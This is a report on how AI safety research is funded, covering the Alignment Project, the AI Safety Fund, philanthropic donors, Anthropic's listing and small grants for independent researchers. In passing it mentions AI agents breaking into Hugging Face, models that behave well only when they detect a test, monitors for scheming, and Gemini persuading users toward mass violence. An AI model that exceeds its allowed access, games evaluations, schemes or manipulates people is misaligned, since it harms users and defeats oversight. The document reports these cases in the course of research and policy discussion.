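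The project's advisers are another possible source of conflicts of interest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists seven on the project's page, who guide its direction and research focus. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. Advising on priorities is different from choosing winners, and AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. AI alignment is also a small field, and a board with no ties to any applicant or company would have lacked much of the relevant expertise. Still, the LawZero grant would be easier to defend if AISI stated that Bengio took no part in the decision.

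Some doubts concern the government more than the researchers. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) discussed the American companies' money alongside questions about Britain's digital sovereignty. The government may find it awkward to criticise OpenAI elsewhere while relying on it for a fifth of a flagship programme's funding. That worry is hard to test, and the sum is small compared with AISI's budget.

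### What the grants have paid for

LawZero is building a system it calls Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to act on its own as little as possible. The system also tracks where each piece of web text came from and how much to trust it.

A grant supports five full-time researchers for two years at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany. They study test awareness, a model's ability to notice when it is being tested. If a model behaved well only when it detected a test, evaluations would overstate how well it behaves. The ELLIS Institute (2026) plans to release its measurement tools, datasets and methods for deliberately training models to show this problem.

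Other grants fund work that uses methods from outside computer science. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is adapting rare-event statistics to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to observe. Dirk Bergemann of Yale University, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are using economic theory to study questions such as what happens when the designers of an AI system choose what it remembers and forgets. Ben Van Roy of Stanford University is working on a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

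One grant may advance capabilities as well as safety. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are testing a training method that should give more predictable results, which could help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. They will also check whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance.

Most of the projects are less than a year old, so results are only beginning to appear. The Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving funded one early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests a technique called alignment midtraining. After a model's basic training, but before it learns to act as an assistant, developers train it on many documents about how an AI should behave. They hope the model will absorb the principles and apply them in situations that later training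 doesn't cover.

Baines and colleagues invented a trading world in which a model must choose one of five ships for each voyage. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained every model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. Finally, they tested the models on voyages where the two conflicted.

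The charter-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study, followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse experiment also weakened the profit motive, from 92% to 46%.

In conversation, both charter-trained versions could describe the rules and endorsed them at about the same rate, but one mostly ignored them when choosing a ship. An evaluator who only asked the models about their values would have missed this difference.

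The models also had trouble with two of the seven rules, which appeared in the documents but not in the practice examples. The documents raised compliance with these two rules from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use better versions of the technique than the public knows about. Their assistant training was also much shorter than a commercial model's. So the result doesn't show that alignment midtraining fails at frontier developers, but it is up to developers to publish evidence that it works.

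Few university groups could have done this study alone. GLM-4.5-Air has about 110 billion parameters, and retraining all of them takes far more memory than the four GPUs a typical academic has. The study is also a small piece of evidence that this kind of funding can support independent research, since a fund backed partly by OpenAI and Anthropic paid for a paper sceptical of a prominent alignment method.

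### The second round that did not open

When the UK government announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it promised a second round for that summer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the plan in March in *Our priority research areas*. By August, however, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason. AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

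Research groups prefer to hire people for more than a year. A professor who used a one-year grant to hire a postdoctoral researcher in early 2026 will need new money in early 2027, and the obvious place to apply has closed. AISI had also told the more than 700 unsuccessful teams that they could revise their proposals for a future round. Of those teams, 41 had reached the shortlist and worked with a sponsor.

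### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is older and smaller than the Alignment Project, and companies had a larger part in creating it. The four developers set it up through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn also contributed, bringing the total to just over $10 million. The founders chose an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, to run the fund so that the companies would be kept at a distance from the grants.

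The AI Safety Fund awarded its first round of grants in 2024 to researchers it had invited. They worked on ways to evaluate the abilities and risks of frontier models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art, general-purpose models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

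That rule keeps the research relevant to products people use, and it means the companies don't have to share unreleased models. But it also prevents grantees from finding a dangerous ability before a model is released. A strict reading would also exclude theory and the many safety studies that use older or smaller models. The Alignment Project has no such rule, which is one reason its list of winners looks so different.

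The fund later held open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, the last of which closed in January 2025. More than 100 teams applied, and fewer than 11% of them won grants. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named the 11 winners, who had received more than $5 million in total, an average of more than $450,000 each.

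Several winners test for specific dangers. Apollo Research is building monitors that look for scheming (hidden pursuit of the wrong goals) based only on an agent's visible behavior. SecureBio is evaluating whether agents can carry out tasks that would help someone cause large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The California Institute of Technology is using AI to detect proteins that imitate known biological threats. That last project does not obviously study a deployed general-purpose model, so the fund may have relaxed its rule by then.

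By the time of the announcement, the fund had lost its outside administrator. The Meridian Institute said in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over the fund. The Forum now manages money meant for independent checks on its members' models. It had to replace Meridian, but the grants would look more independent if it had hired another outside administrator.

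The takeover matters most for future grants. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in AI safety and security, and its staff can presumably now decide which obstacles count. They know the technical problems well, but they work for an organisation that the developers fund. The remaining money can be at most about half of the original sum, minus whatever the first round cost. There was no sign of another open call by December 2026. Proposals for companies to pool money for evaluations rather than research raise the same question of who should control the money.

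### The two funds compared

| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A panel and selection board at AISI; funders may add their own scores | The Meridian Institute until 2025, then the Frontier Model Forum |
| Who may apply | Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country | Invited researchers at first, then open calls |
| What they may study | Alignment and control, including theory | Deployed frontier models, under the 2024 rule |
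| Funded | 60 of more than 800 | 11 of more than 100 in the open calls |
| Average grant | About £450,000 ($600,000) | At least $455,000 in the open calls |
| From deadline to announcement | Five months | Eleven months |
| Next round | Promised for summer 2026, then dropped | None announced |

The Alignment Project is better protected from company influence, since a government body runs it and most of its reviewers are independent of the industry. It was also faster, though the comparison is rough because both funds may have told winners well before they told the public. The ELLIS Institute, for example, announced its grant ten days before the UK government did. The AI Safety Fund's advantage is its focus on evaluating the strongest models in use, which is expensive and gets less support from AISI's alignment grants.

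Neither the Alignment Project nor the AI Safety Fund has proved a dependable source of money. Both rely on backers who pay in once and can leave without explaining why. An independent administrator can't make a funder pay again, though it does protect researchers from the funder's preferences.

### Other public grants in Britain and Canada

AISI has run two smaller programmes. Its Systemic Safety Grants, the first grants it awarded, gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study what happens when AI is used in hospitals, courts, banks and other institutions. For example, a University of Nottingham project is working out how to investigate AI accidents and learn from them. Two public research agencies led the review of more than 300 applications and used over 150 outside reviewers to draw up a shortlist of 82, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. This process was slower and more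 conventional than the Alignment Project's one-week screening, but the success rate was similar, at under 7%.

The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered universities and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. According to the timetable in the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants could expect a decision in about ten weeks. That speed would suit evaluators, because a model can be out of date within a year.

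Canada's funding is closer to a standing programme. Its government gave C$27 million (roughly £15 million) for research through CIFAR, a research organisation that runs the programme for the national AI safety institute. In June 2025, CIFAR awarded ten one-year grants of C$100,000, each supporting up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Including the four Alignment Project grants, the programme had 16 projects by February 2026, and CIFAR announced more in March.

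The directors initially chose to focus on known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten human survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). Joining the Alignment Project let Canada support work on that longer-term problem without setting up its own selection process. The Canadian grants are much smaller than the British average, but researchers in Canada have had several chances to apply in two years.

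### The money beside developers' spending

Quinn, writing for the technology news site Digit, asked whether safety funding on this scale can keep pace with the industry. According to its accounts, Anthropic spent about $61 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the Alignment Project's £27 million would cover about 14 hours of spending, and the AI Safety Fund's $10 million would cover about four.

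The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, because grants mostly pay for people's time and much alignment research needs little compute. A better measure of the shortage is the number of good proposals that went unfunded. At the average grant, funding the 41 shortlisted teams that AISI turned down would have cost about £18 million, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in ten hours. The real shortfall among those teams was probably smaller, since some of their proposals were presumably weak.

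## Redwood Research and FAR.AI: nonprofits funded by philanthropy

Some of the larger safety nonprofits avoid depending on one-year grants by relying on wealthy donors, who can promise money for several years and attach few conditions. FAR.AI and Redwood Research are two American examples. Both have grown quickly this way, but most of their money comes from a few technology fortunes that increasingly depend on the value of AI companies.

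### FAR.AI's $30 million

FAR.AI started in 2022 and studies problems such as deception by AI models and the models' vulnerability to attack. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. The announcement lists five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Georgetown research centre CSET and the AI Safety Fund.

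FAR.AI plans to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. It is also setting up fellowships for at least 20 people a year and a team to work out how regulators could verify developers' safety claims. It will hold three research workshops a year instead of two, with some in Asia and the Global South.

Suppose each researcher costs $300,000 a year, including office space and compute. Thirty researchers would cost $9 million a year, so $30 million would last a little over three years if FAR.AI spent it on nothing else. FAR.AI also pays for fellowships and events, so the money would run out sooner.

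FAR.AI presents its variety of funders as a source of stability and independence. The announcement doesn't say how the $30 million is divided among the five funders, so it's unclear how much stability the variety provides. If Coefficient Giving promised most of the money, losing that one funder would still be a disaster. The developers' share is probably small, since an average grant from the AI Safety Fund, which they helped to set up, would be about 1.5% of the total.

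### Redwood's grants

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, has depended on Coefficient Giving from the start. In 2021, Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave Redwood four grants totaling $9.42 million. It added $10.7 million in 2022 to cover 18 months, and $5.3 million in 2023. In November 2025, Redwood received $36 million, more than the earlier grants combined, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

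Smith does not give the length of the new grant. The 2022 grant averaged about $7.1 million a year. At that rate, $36 million would last about five years, or two and a half if Redwood doubled its spending.

The earlier grants were for general support, so Redwood could spend them on whatever it thought most useful. A project grant pays for specific work that the funder has approved in advance. The difference became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside organisations to analyse the incident.

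Nobody could have written a grant proposal for that investigation in advance. A team that applied for money the day after the break-in would have waited until December under the Alignment Project's timetable, or until the following June under the AI Safety Fund's. Redwood already had researchers on salary who could set aside their other work.

Long-term money also makes it easier to hire. An experienced researcher with an offer from an AI company is unlikely to choose a nonprofit that can promise only a year's pay. An organisation with several years' funding can also refuse a developer's fee, or drop a project if the developer wants to control what the organisation publishes. Redwood could afford to investigate the break-in whether or not OpenAI paid. But it needed OpenAI's invitation, because a grant doesn't give anyone access to a company's internal records.

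Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that organisations like Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. Berger has an obvious stake in that conclusion, but Redwood's grant history supports it. Redwood would therefore be in serious trouble if Coefficient lost interest or ran short of money.

### Four funders and their fortunes

Four funders stand out, though only two have even a rough annual figure for their giving.

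| Funder | Source of the money | Annual giving |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna | About $1 billion for AI, expected in 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic | Roughly $30 million across all causes |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy | Unclear for AI safety |
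| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | Unclear for AI safety |

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of the funders with a known figure. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. Smith reports that it was on course for $2 billion in 2026. Its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected about $1 billion of Moskovitz and Tuna's money to go to AI grants that year. That amount may include policy work and training as well as research, but it is more than 30 times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole budget.

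The OpenAI Foundation could become a rival to Coefficient. Berger expects the two to overlap in several areas, including "AI resilience", which covers ways to help society withstand harm from AI. But a nonprofit that wants to stay independent of OpenAI may not want the foundation's money, because that money comes from OpenAI shares.

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If together they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average. If several of them think a researcher's idea is misguided, the researcher may have nowhere else to seek funding, even if the idea is good.

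### The $40 billion projection

Much more money may be coming. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. In an interview published in September, Berger told Smith that the donors would give roughly $40 billion a year if they spent 10% of their assets annually, as Ransohoff had assumed. Berger compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of all US giving.

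This projection covers all causes, and AI safety might get only a small part of the money. The projection also depends on how quickly donors spend. US law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, which would be $18.5 billion a year from $370 billion. Donor-advised funds, accounts in which people set money aside for charity and choose the recipients later, have no annual minimum. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, by the philanthropy adviser Geneva Global, predicts that the new donors' spending will be closer to the minimum than to the optimists' figure.

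One reason to expect them to move faster is that people who believe AI will transform the world within a few years have little reason to save their money for future decades. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, makes a similar point in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), but also notes that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their wealth.

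### What Anthropic's listing has produced

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company sold them at $83 each, a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Most of the large charitable promises predate the listing, and little of the money can be transferred yet. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $74 billion on 23 November, and the fund can receive more shares if the company's value rises far enough. Anthropic has not announced when it will start giving the money away. Anthropic owns the fund, which is itself a company, so a safety group that accepted a grant from it would be taking a frontier developer's money.

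About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity, and the company adds one or three shares for each one pledged, depending on how long the employee has worked there. TechCrunch estimated the pledges at $23 billion and the company's matching shares at $53 billion, using a share price of $95. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's registration statement describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they have no legal force. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell.

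Smaller sums are closer to being spent. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a programme that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. None of these four commitments pays for independent technical research on safety. Pollard reports that in the week of the listing, the US Treasury secretary said at least one co-founder would soon donate to a government savings programme for children.

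The value of all these promises changes with the share price. In October, when Anthropic was still private, the founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Less than a month later, the same 80% was worth about 40% more at the listing price. Each $1 change in the share price raises or lowers the value of the Public Benefit Fund by about $847 million, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in all of 2026.

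### If AI companies lose their value

An organisation with several funders is usually safer than one with a single funder, but only if the funders don't all run out of money at the same time. Suppose a nonprofit has three funders, each with a 10% chance of stopping within two years. If these risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If all three own shares in the same AI companies, and would stop only if those shares collapsed, the chance of losing all three is 10%.

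FAR.AI's list of supporters is closer to the second case than it looks. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both depend on early investors in Anthropic. The Moskovitz and Schmidt fortunes began at Meta and Google, which are now also AI companies. The AI Safety Fund depends on AI developers, and two of its other backers, Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, also support FAR.AI by other routes.

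Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Here, the money available to scrutinize AI companies would depend on how highly investors value those companies.

Austin Chen, a co-founder of the charity-funding platform Manifund, asked people who work on safety funding how likely it is that the value or revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier developers will fall drastically within two years, by 80% for example (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). One commenter, who is generally optimistic about the companies, thought the chance was "not that low" and would have guessed higher than the 10% that Anthropic's model Claude had given. These are quick opinions from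 a group of about five people, so they show that informed people take the risk seriously but are of little use as a forecast.

Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI. Pollard, citing the New York Times, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. That deals with one conflict of interest, but if the nonprofit funds grants by selling the shares, a fall in their price will still mean smaller grants.

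Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter so much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI stalled. This argument has some merit. If progress slowed sharply, researchers would have more time to solve the same problems, and some people laid off by AI companies might accept a nonprofit's salary.

But a company's value can fall without AI becoming less dangerous. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI. A price war would also reduce profits while spreading the technology further. Models that people have already downloaded would remain in use. Safety work would be as necessary as before, but its budgets would be smaller.

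If the share price fell 80% from its level on 23 November, the Public Benefit Fund would shrink from $74 billion to about $15 billion. That is still 15 times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026, so a crash would not necessarily leave the field poorer than it is today. Organisations that expand because they expect the new money face a more immediate danger. If FAR.AI hired 50 more people based on pledges and the shares then collapsed, it would have to dismiss them.

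Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a major source of money for effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety philanthropy, until the exchange collapsed in 2022. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes the movement as still dealing with the consequences. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal-welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But adding funders does little to reduce the risk if they all own the same shares.

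Donors could reduce the risk by selling some of their AI shares and buying other assets once the restrictions on sales end. They could also pay multi-year grants in advance, so that a nonprofit already has the money when prices fall. One of Chen's commenters reported that some Anthropic employees think a slump in AI would bring down the whole economy. If they are right, selling would help less. Paying in advance works in either case, but makes it harder for donors to withdraw from an organisation that is doing poor work.

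### Paying for a regulator's tests

Government budgets don't depend directly on AI share prices, but public bodies often lack the staff to test models. Berger told Smith that government institutes had struggled to keep their staff, and some philanthropists are trying to make up for the shortage. Founders Pledge, a charity that encourages entrepreneurs to give away part of their wealth, made five grants worth about $1.16 million in the first half of 2026 and explains what they were for in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

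| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of manipulation for the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month project on tests of manipulation for the same office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and media work in defence of Britain's AI safety policies |
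| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of evaluation results |

The EU AI Office was due to gain the power to enforce the European Union's rules on frontier models on 2 August 2026. According to Founders Pledge, it had a mandate to check whether models manipulate people but lacked the capacity to do so. FAR.AI had already worked on this problem and found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request made directly. Google then built its own tests and cut the rate at which Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Google is also one of the companies behind the AI Safety Fund, so it indirectly supports the organization that exposed this serious fault in its product.

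About two-thirds of the Founders Pledge money went to testing or to making test results easier to compare. The grants were small enough to arrange quickly before a deadline. Funding tests this way is a sensible use of philanthropy but a poor permanent arrangement, because a regulator that relies on donated tests will know most about the dangers that interest donors. Its government may also feel less need to pay for testing itself.

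The British grant is different because it pays for political persuasion. Founders Pledge believed that government support for the country's AI safety work had weakened, and that defending the UK AI Security Institute would be cheaper than rebuilding it. That may be true, but public opinion research and press coverage do not help anyone test a model.

### More money than good projects

Some funders say that money is no longer the main constraint. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, had noticed this by early 2025. Favaloro wrote that the organisation had too few grantmakers, but had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes many critical gaps for which Coefficient Giving has not received good applications. Drawing on Ransohoff's essay, Asterisk's *What should we do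 about all this AI money?* claims that new donations in general will arrive faster than anyone can use them.

The size of the field makes this plausible. At $300,000 a researcher, $1 billion a year would pay for more than 3,300 people, while the specialised testing organisations had only a few hundred staff in January 2026. Coefficient's AI money covers more than testing, but no field can multiply its trained staff several times in a year without hiring people who are not ready for the work. An organisation that doubles in size, as FAR.AI plans to, also has to find managers and supervisors for its new staff.

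Applications to the Alignment Project suggest the opposite. Funding the 41 shortlisted teams that it turned down would have cost only about 2.5% of what Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026. If those proposals were good, funders and researchers are not finding each other, but good projects really are scarce if experienced grantmakers read the proposals and still declined to fund them. The Alignment Project could help settle this by sharing the shortlisted proposals, with the applicants' consent, and publishing how many of them found money elsewhere.

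Both shortages probably exist. Donors have plenty of money for proven teams and for projects they already want, but little time to examine an unfamiliar proposal from Jodhpur or Nairobi. Coefficient closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time identifying gaps and recruiting people to fill them. That may produce better organisations, but it favours people the grantmakers already know or can easily find.

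## A researcher without an institution: small grants, fellowships and donated compute

Researchers who have no employer and know no grantmakers depend on funders that accept applications from strangers. Several exist, and the fastest decide within a week. Their rules on where applicants live and what they study are a bigger problem than how long they take to decide.

Suppose a researcher in Nairobi, with no university post, wants to measure how reliably AI agents complete public-service tasks in Swahili, such as registering a birth or renewing a business permit. The researcher writes 60 tasks in both Swahili and English and builds a mock government website for the agents to use. Four models attempt each version five times:

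60 tasks × 2 languages × 5 repeats × 4 models = 2,400 rollouts

The English runs are for comparison. An agent that fails a task only in Swahili has a problem with the language, while failure in both languages probably means the task itself is hard for the agent.

### A six-month budget

Every quantity and price in this budget is an assumption.

| Item | Assumed quantity and price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
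| Living costs | 6 months at $1,500 | $9,000 |
| Model access | 2,400 rollouts at $2.50 | $6,000 |
| Native-speaker annotators | 220 hours at $10 | $2,200 |
| Mock website and hosting | Lump sum | $800 |
| Contingency | 15% of the items above | $2,700 |
| **Total** | | **$20,700** |

Model access is the least certain item in the budget. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard paid an average of $1.84 per rollout, and the budget assumes a higher figure because models usually need more tokens for Swahili than for the same text in English. If rollouts on the four models cost $10 each, model access alone would cost $24,000.

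The annotators spend three hours writing and checking each task, and ten minutes grading each of 240 Swahili rollouts, a fifth of the total. Software grades the rest by checking whether the right form reached the mock website. With sixty tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a large gap between the two languages but too large to rank similar models.

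A pilot would be much cheaper. Running 20 tasks on one model takes 200 rollouts, or $500 at the assumed price. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people for careers in AI safety, began its grants programme at about this scale. Its *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 grants averaging about $650, mostly for compute and API credits.

### Where to apply

Manifund, a charity-funding platform, lists funders and their terms in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. The table draws on this list and on the funders' own pages.

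| Route | Pays | Who may apply | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | Individuals, except in 23 countries and territories | About 5 days |
| Manifund proposal | Up to $500,000, usually far less | Anyone | Days, if a donor is interested |
| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | Mostly $25,000–$150,000 | Anyone with a Manifund proposal | About a week |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, Berlin | Not published | Individuals and new organisations anywhere | First reply within 21 days |
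| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000 | Individuals and organisations | 6–8 weeks, with delays |
| Lightcone Commons | Varies by funder | Individuals and organisations anywhere | Depends on the next round |
| Foresight Institute hubs | $30,000–$100,000, an office and compute | Mainly people who will work in San Francisco or Berlin | About 3 months; closed 31 October |
| Schmidt Sciences | Up to $1 million in its latest call | Mainly academics | Months; closed 9 August |

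A Rapid Grant is the best fit for the researcher in Nairobi. It can cover living costs as well as compute, and the application takes about 15 minutes, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*. The budget is $700 over the limit, but testing three models instead of four would reduce it to $18,860. That would still be an unusually large request, since BlueDot has awarded $4.3 million in 1,359 Rapid Grants, an average of about $3,200. BlueDot also favours people who have taken its courses or are active in the field.

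Manifund relies partly on regranting, in which a funder gives chosen individuals a budget to award as grants at their discretion. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in the 2025 programme, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. A researcher would post a public proposal and hope that a regrantor funded it. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists the 146 grants they made between April 2025 and June 2026, about three-quarters of which were for $10,000 or less. Some of the larger grants paid for evaluation, including $50,000 for Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests, and $150,000 for Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney.

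One regrantor's support can attract others. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes how Evan Hubinger of Anthropic funded the first proposal posted by the research group Timaeus, and two more regrantors then added money because he had. This helps applicants whom a regrantor already knows. Manifund also notes that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI labs, so an independent evaluator may have to ask a developer's employee for money to test that developer's model.

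Open rounds are highly competitive. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, split $1 million among 33 of 581 applications. The success rate was 5.7%, lower than the Alignment Project's, and the average grant was about $30,000.

For years the obvious place to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. The fund went from making 100–200 grants a year to 20 in 2025, and closed in August 2026. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million, enough for about 23 grants of the old average size. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* invites applications from individuals at any time, and the Nairobi budget is within its usual range. But by 1 November the new fund had not published any grants, and EA Funds warned on the application form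 that replies would be slow.

Lightcone Commons pools money from several donors. It expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Oliver Habryka, who launched the platform, explains in *Lightcone Commons* how the donors share costs. If one would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. The platform imports applications from Manifund, so one proposal can reach both. Applications for the December round were due three weeks before it closed in mid-December, so anyone applying in early December would have to wait for the next round.

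The two best-resourced options suit this researcher least. Foresight Institute wants people in its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* program to work together in its hubs, so it considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. It also prioritizes projects that use AI as their main tool, while the Nairobi project studies AI. Schmidt Sciences mostly funds academic research, with awards of up to $5 million in one of its 2026 calls, according to the directory *Funding*. By 1 November, Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners from any of its three AI safety calls that year, although it had promised decisions on two of them by summer. An individual's best chance of getting Schmidt funding is probably to join a university team's bid.

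The topic may be a bigger obstacle than the amount. Most of these funders want to prevent catastrophes rather than errors such as an agent registering a birth under the wrong name. The researcher could reasonably argue that agents are harder to oversee in Swahili when nobody has measured their behaviour in the language, or could add tests of whether safety filters work in it. Either would make a grant more likely, but would also move the project away from the public services it was meant to study. The GTR AI Safety Fund may be the most receptive, because its interests include AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. A German technology investor launched the fund in September with €50 million to spend over three to seven years.

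### Sprints and fellowships

Apart Research, a nonprofit that studies manipulation by AI, runs weekend research competitions called sprints. Anyone can enter, and a weekend is long enough to build and test the first ten Swahili tasks. Apart Research counts more than 8,700 sprint participants, 1,700 projects, 100 research fellows and 60 publications. Even if every fellow started in a sprint, only about one in 87 participants became a fellow. A sprint is a quick way to produce evidence for a grant application but an unlikely source of income. When Apart's own funding was due to run out in June 2025, four Manifund regrantors gave it $115,000.

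Mentored fellowships offer far more support, but fellows have to move. The best known is MATS, which places researchers with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere for 12 weeks. For the programme starting in January 2027, MATS pays $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and gives fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for compute. Over 12 weeks, that is about $17,700 in pay and up to $44,000 in compute, which would buy more than 17,000 rollouts at the price in the Nairobi budget. More than 80% of fellows then receive funding for another 6 to 12 months, according to the terms MATS published for its autumn 2026 programme.

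The timetable is slow. Applications closed on 6 September 2026, offers went out in November and work starts on 19 January, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. A fellow also needs a mentor who wants to supervise the project, and a mentor at a frontier developer may be more interested in research on deception than in research on birth certificates. Selective full-time programmes of this kind accept roughly 3–10% of applicants, according to a forum estimate quoted in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

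The newer MATS Residency suits people with their own research agenda. It pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months, and residents spend at least a third of that time in a MATS office. It takes up to 30 people a year from any country, and applications next open in March 2027, according to MATS. Finishing and publishing the Swahili pilot by then would make the researcher's application much stronger.

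### Donated compute

Some organisations give researchers computing power instead of money. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has lent safety researchers free time on a shared cluster of data-centre GPUs, where jobs wait in a queue. A cluster suits research on open-weight models but can't run the leading closed ones.

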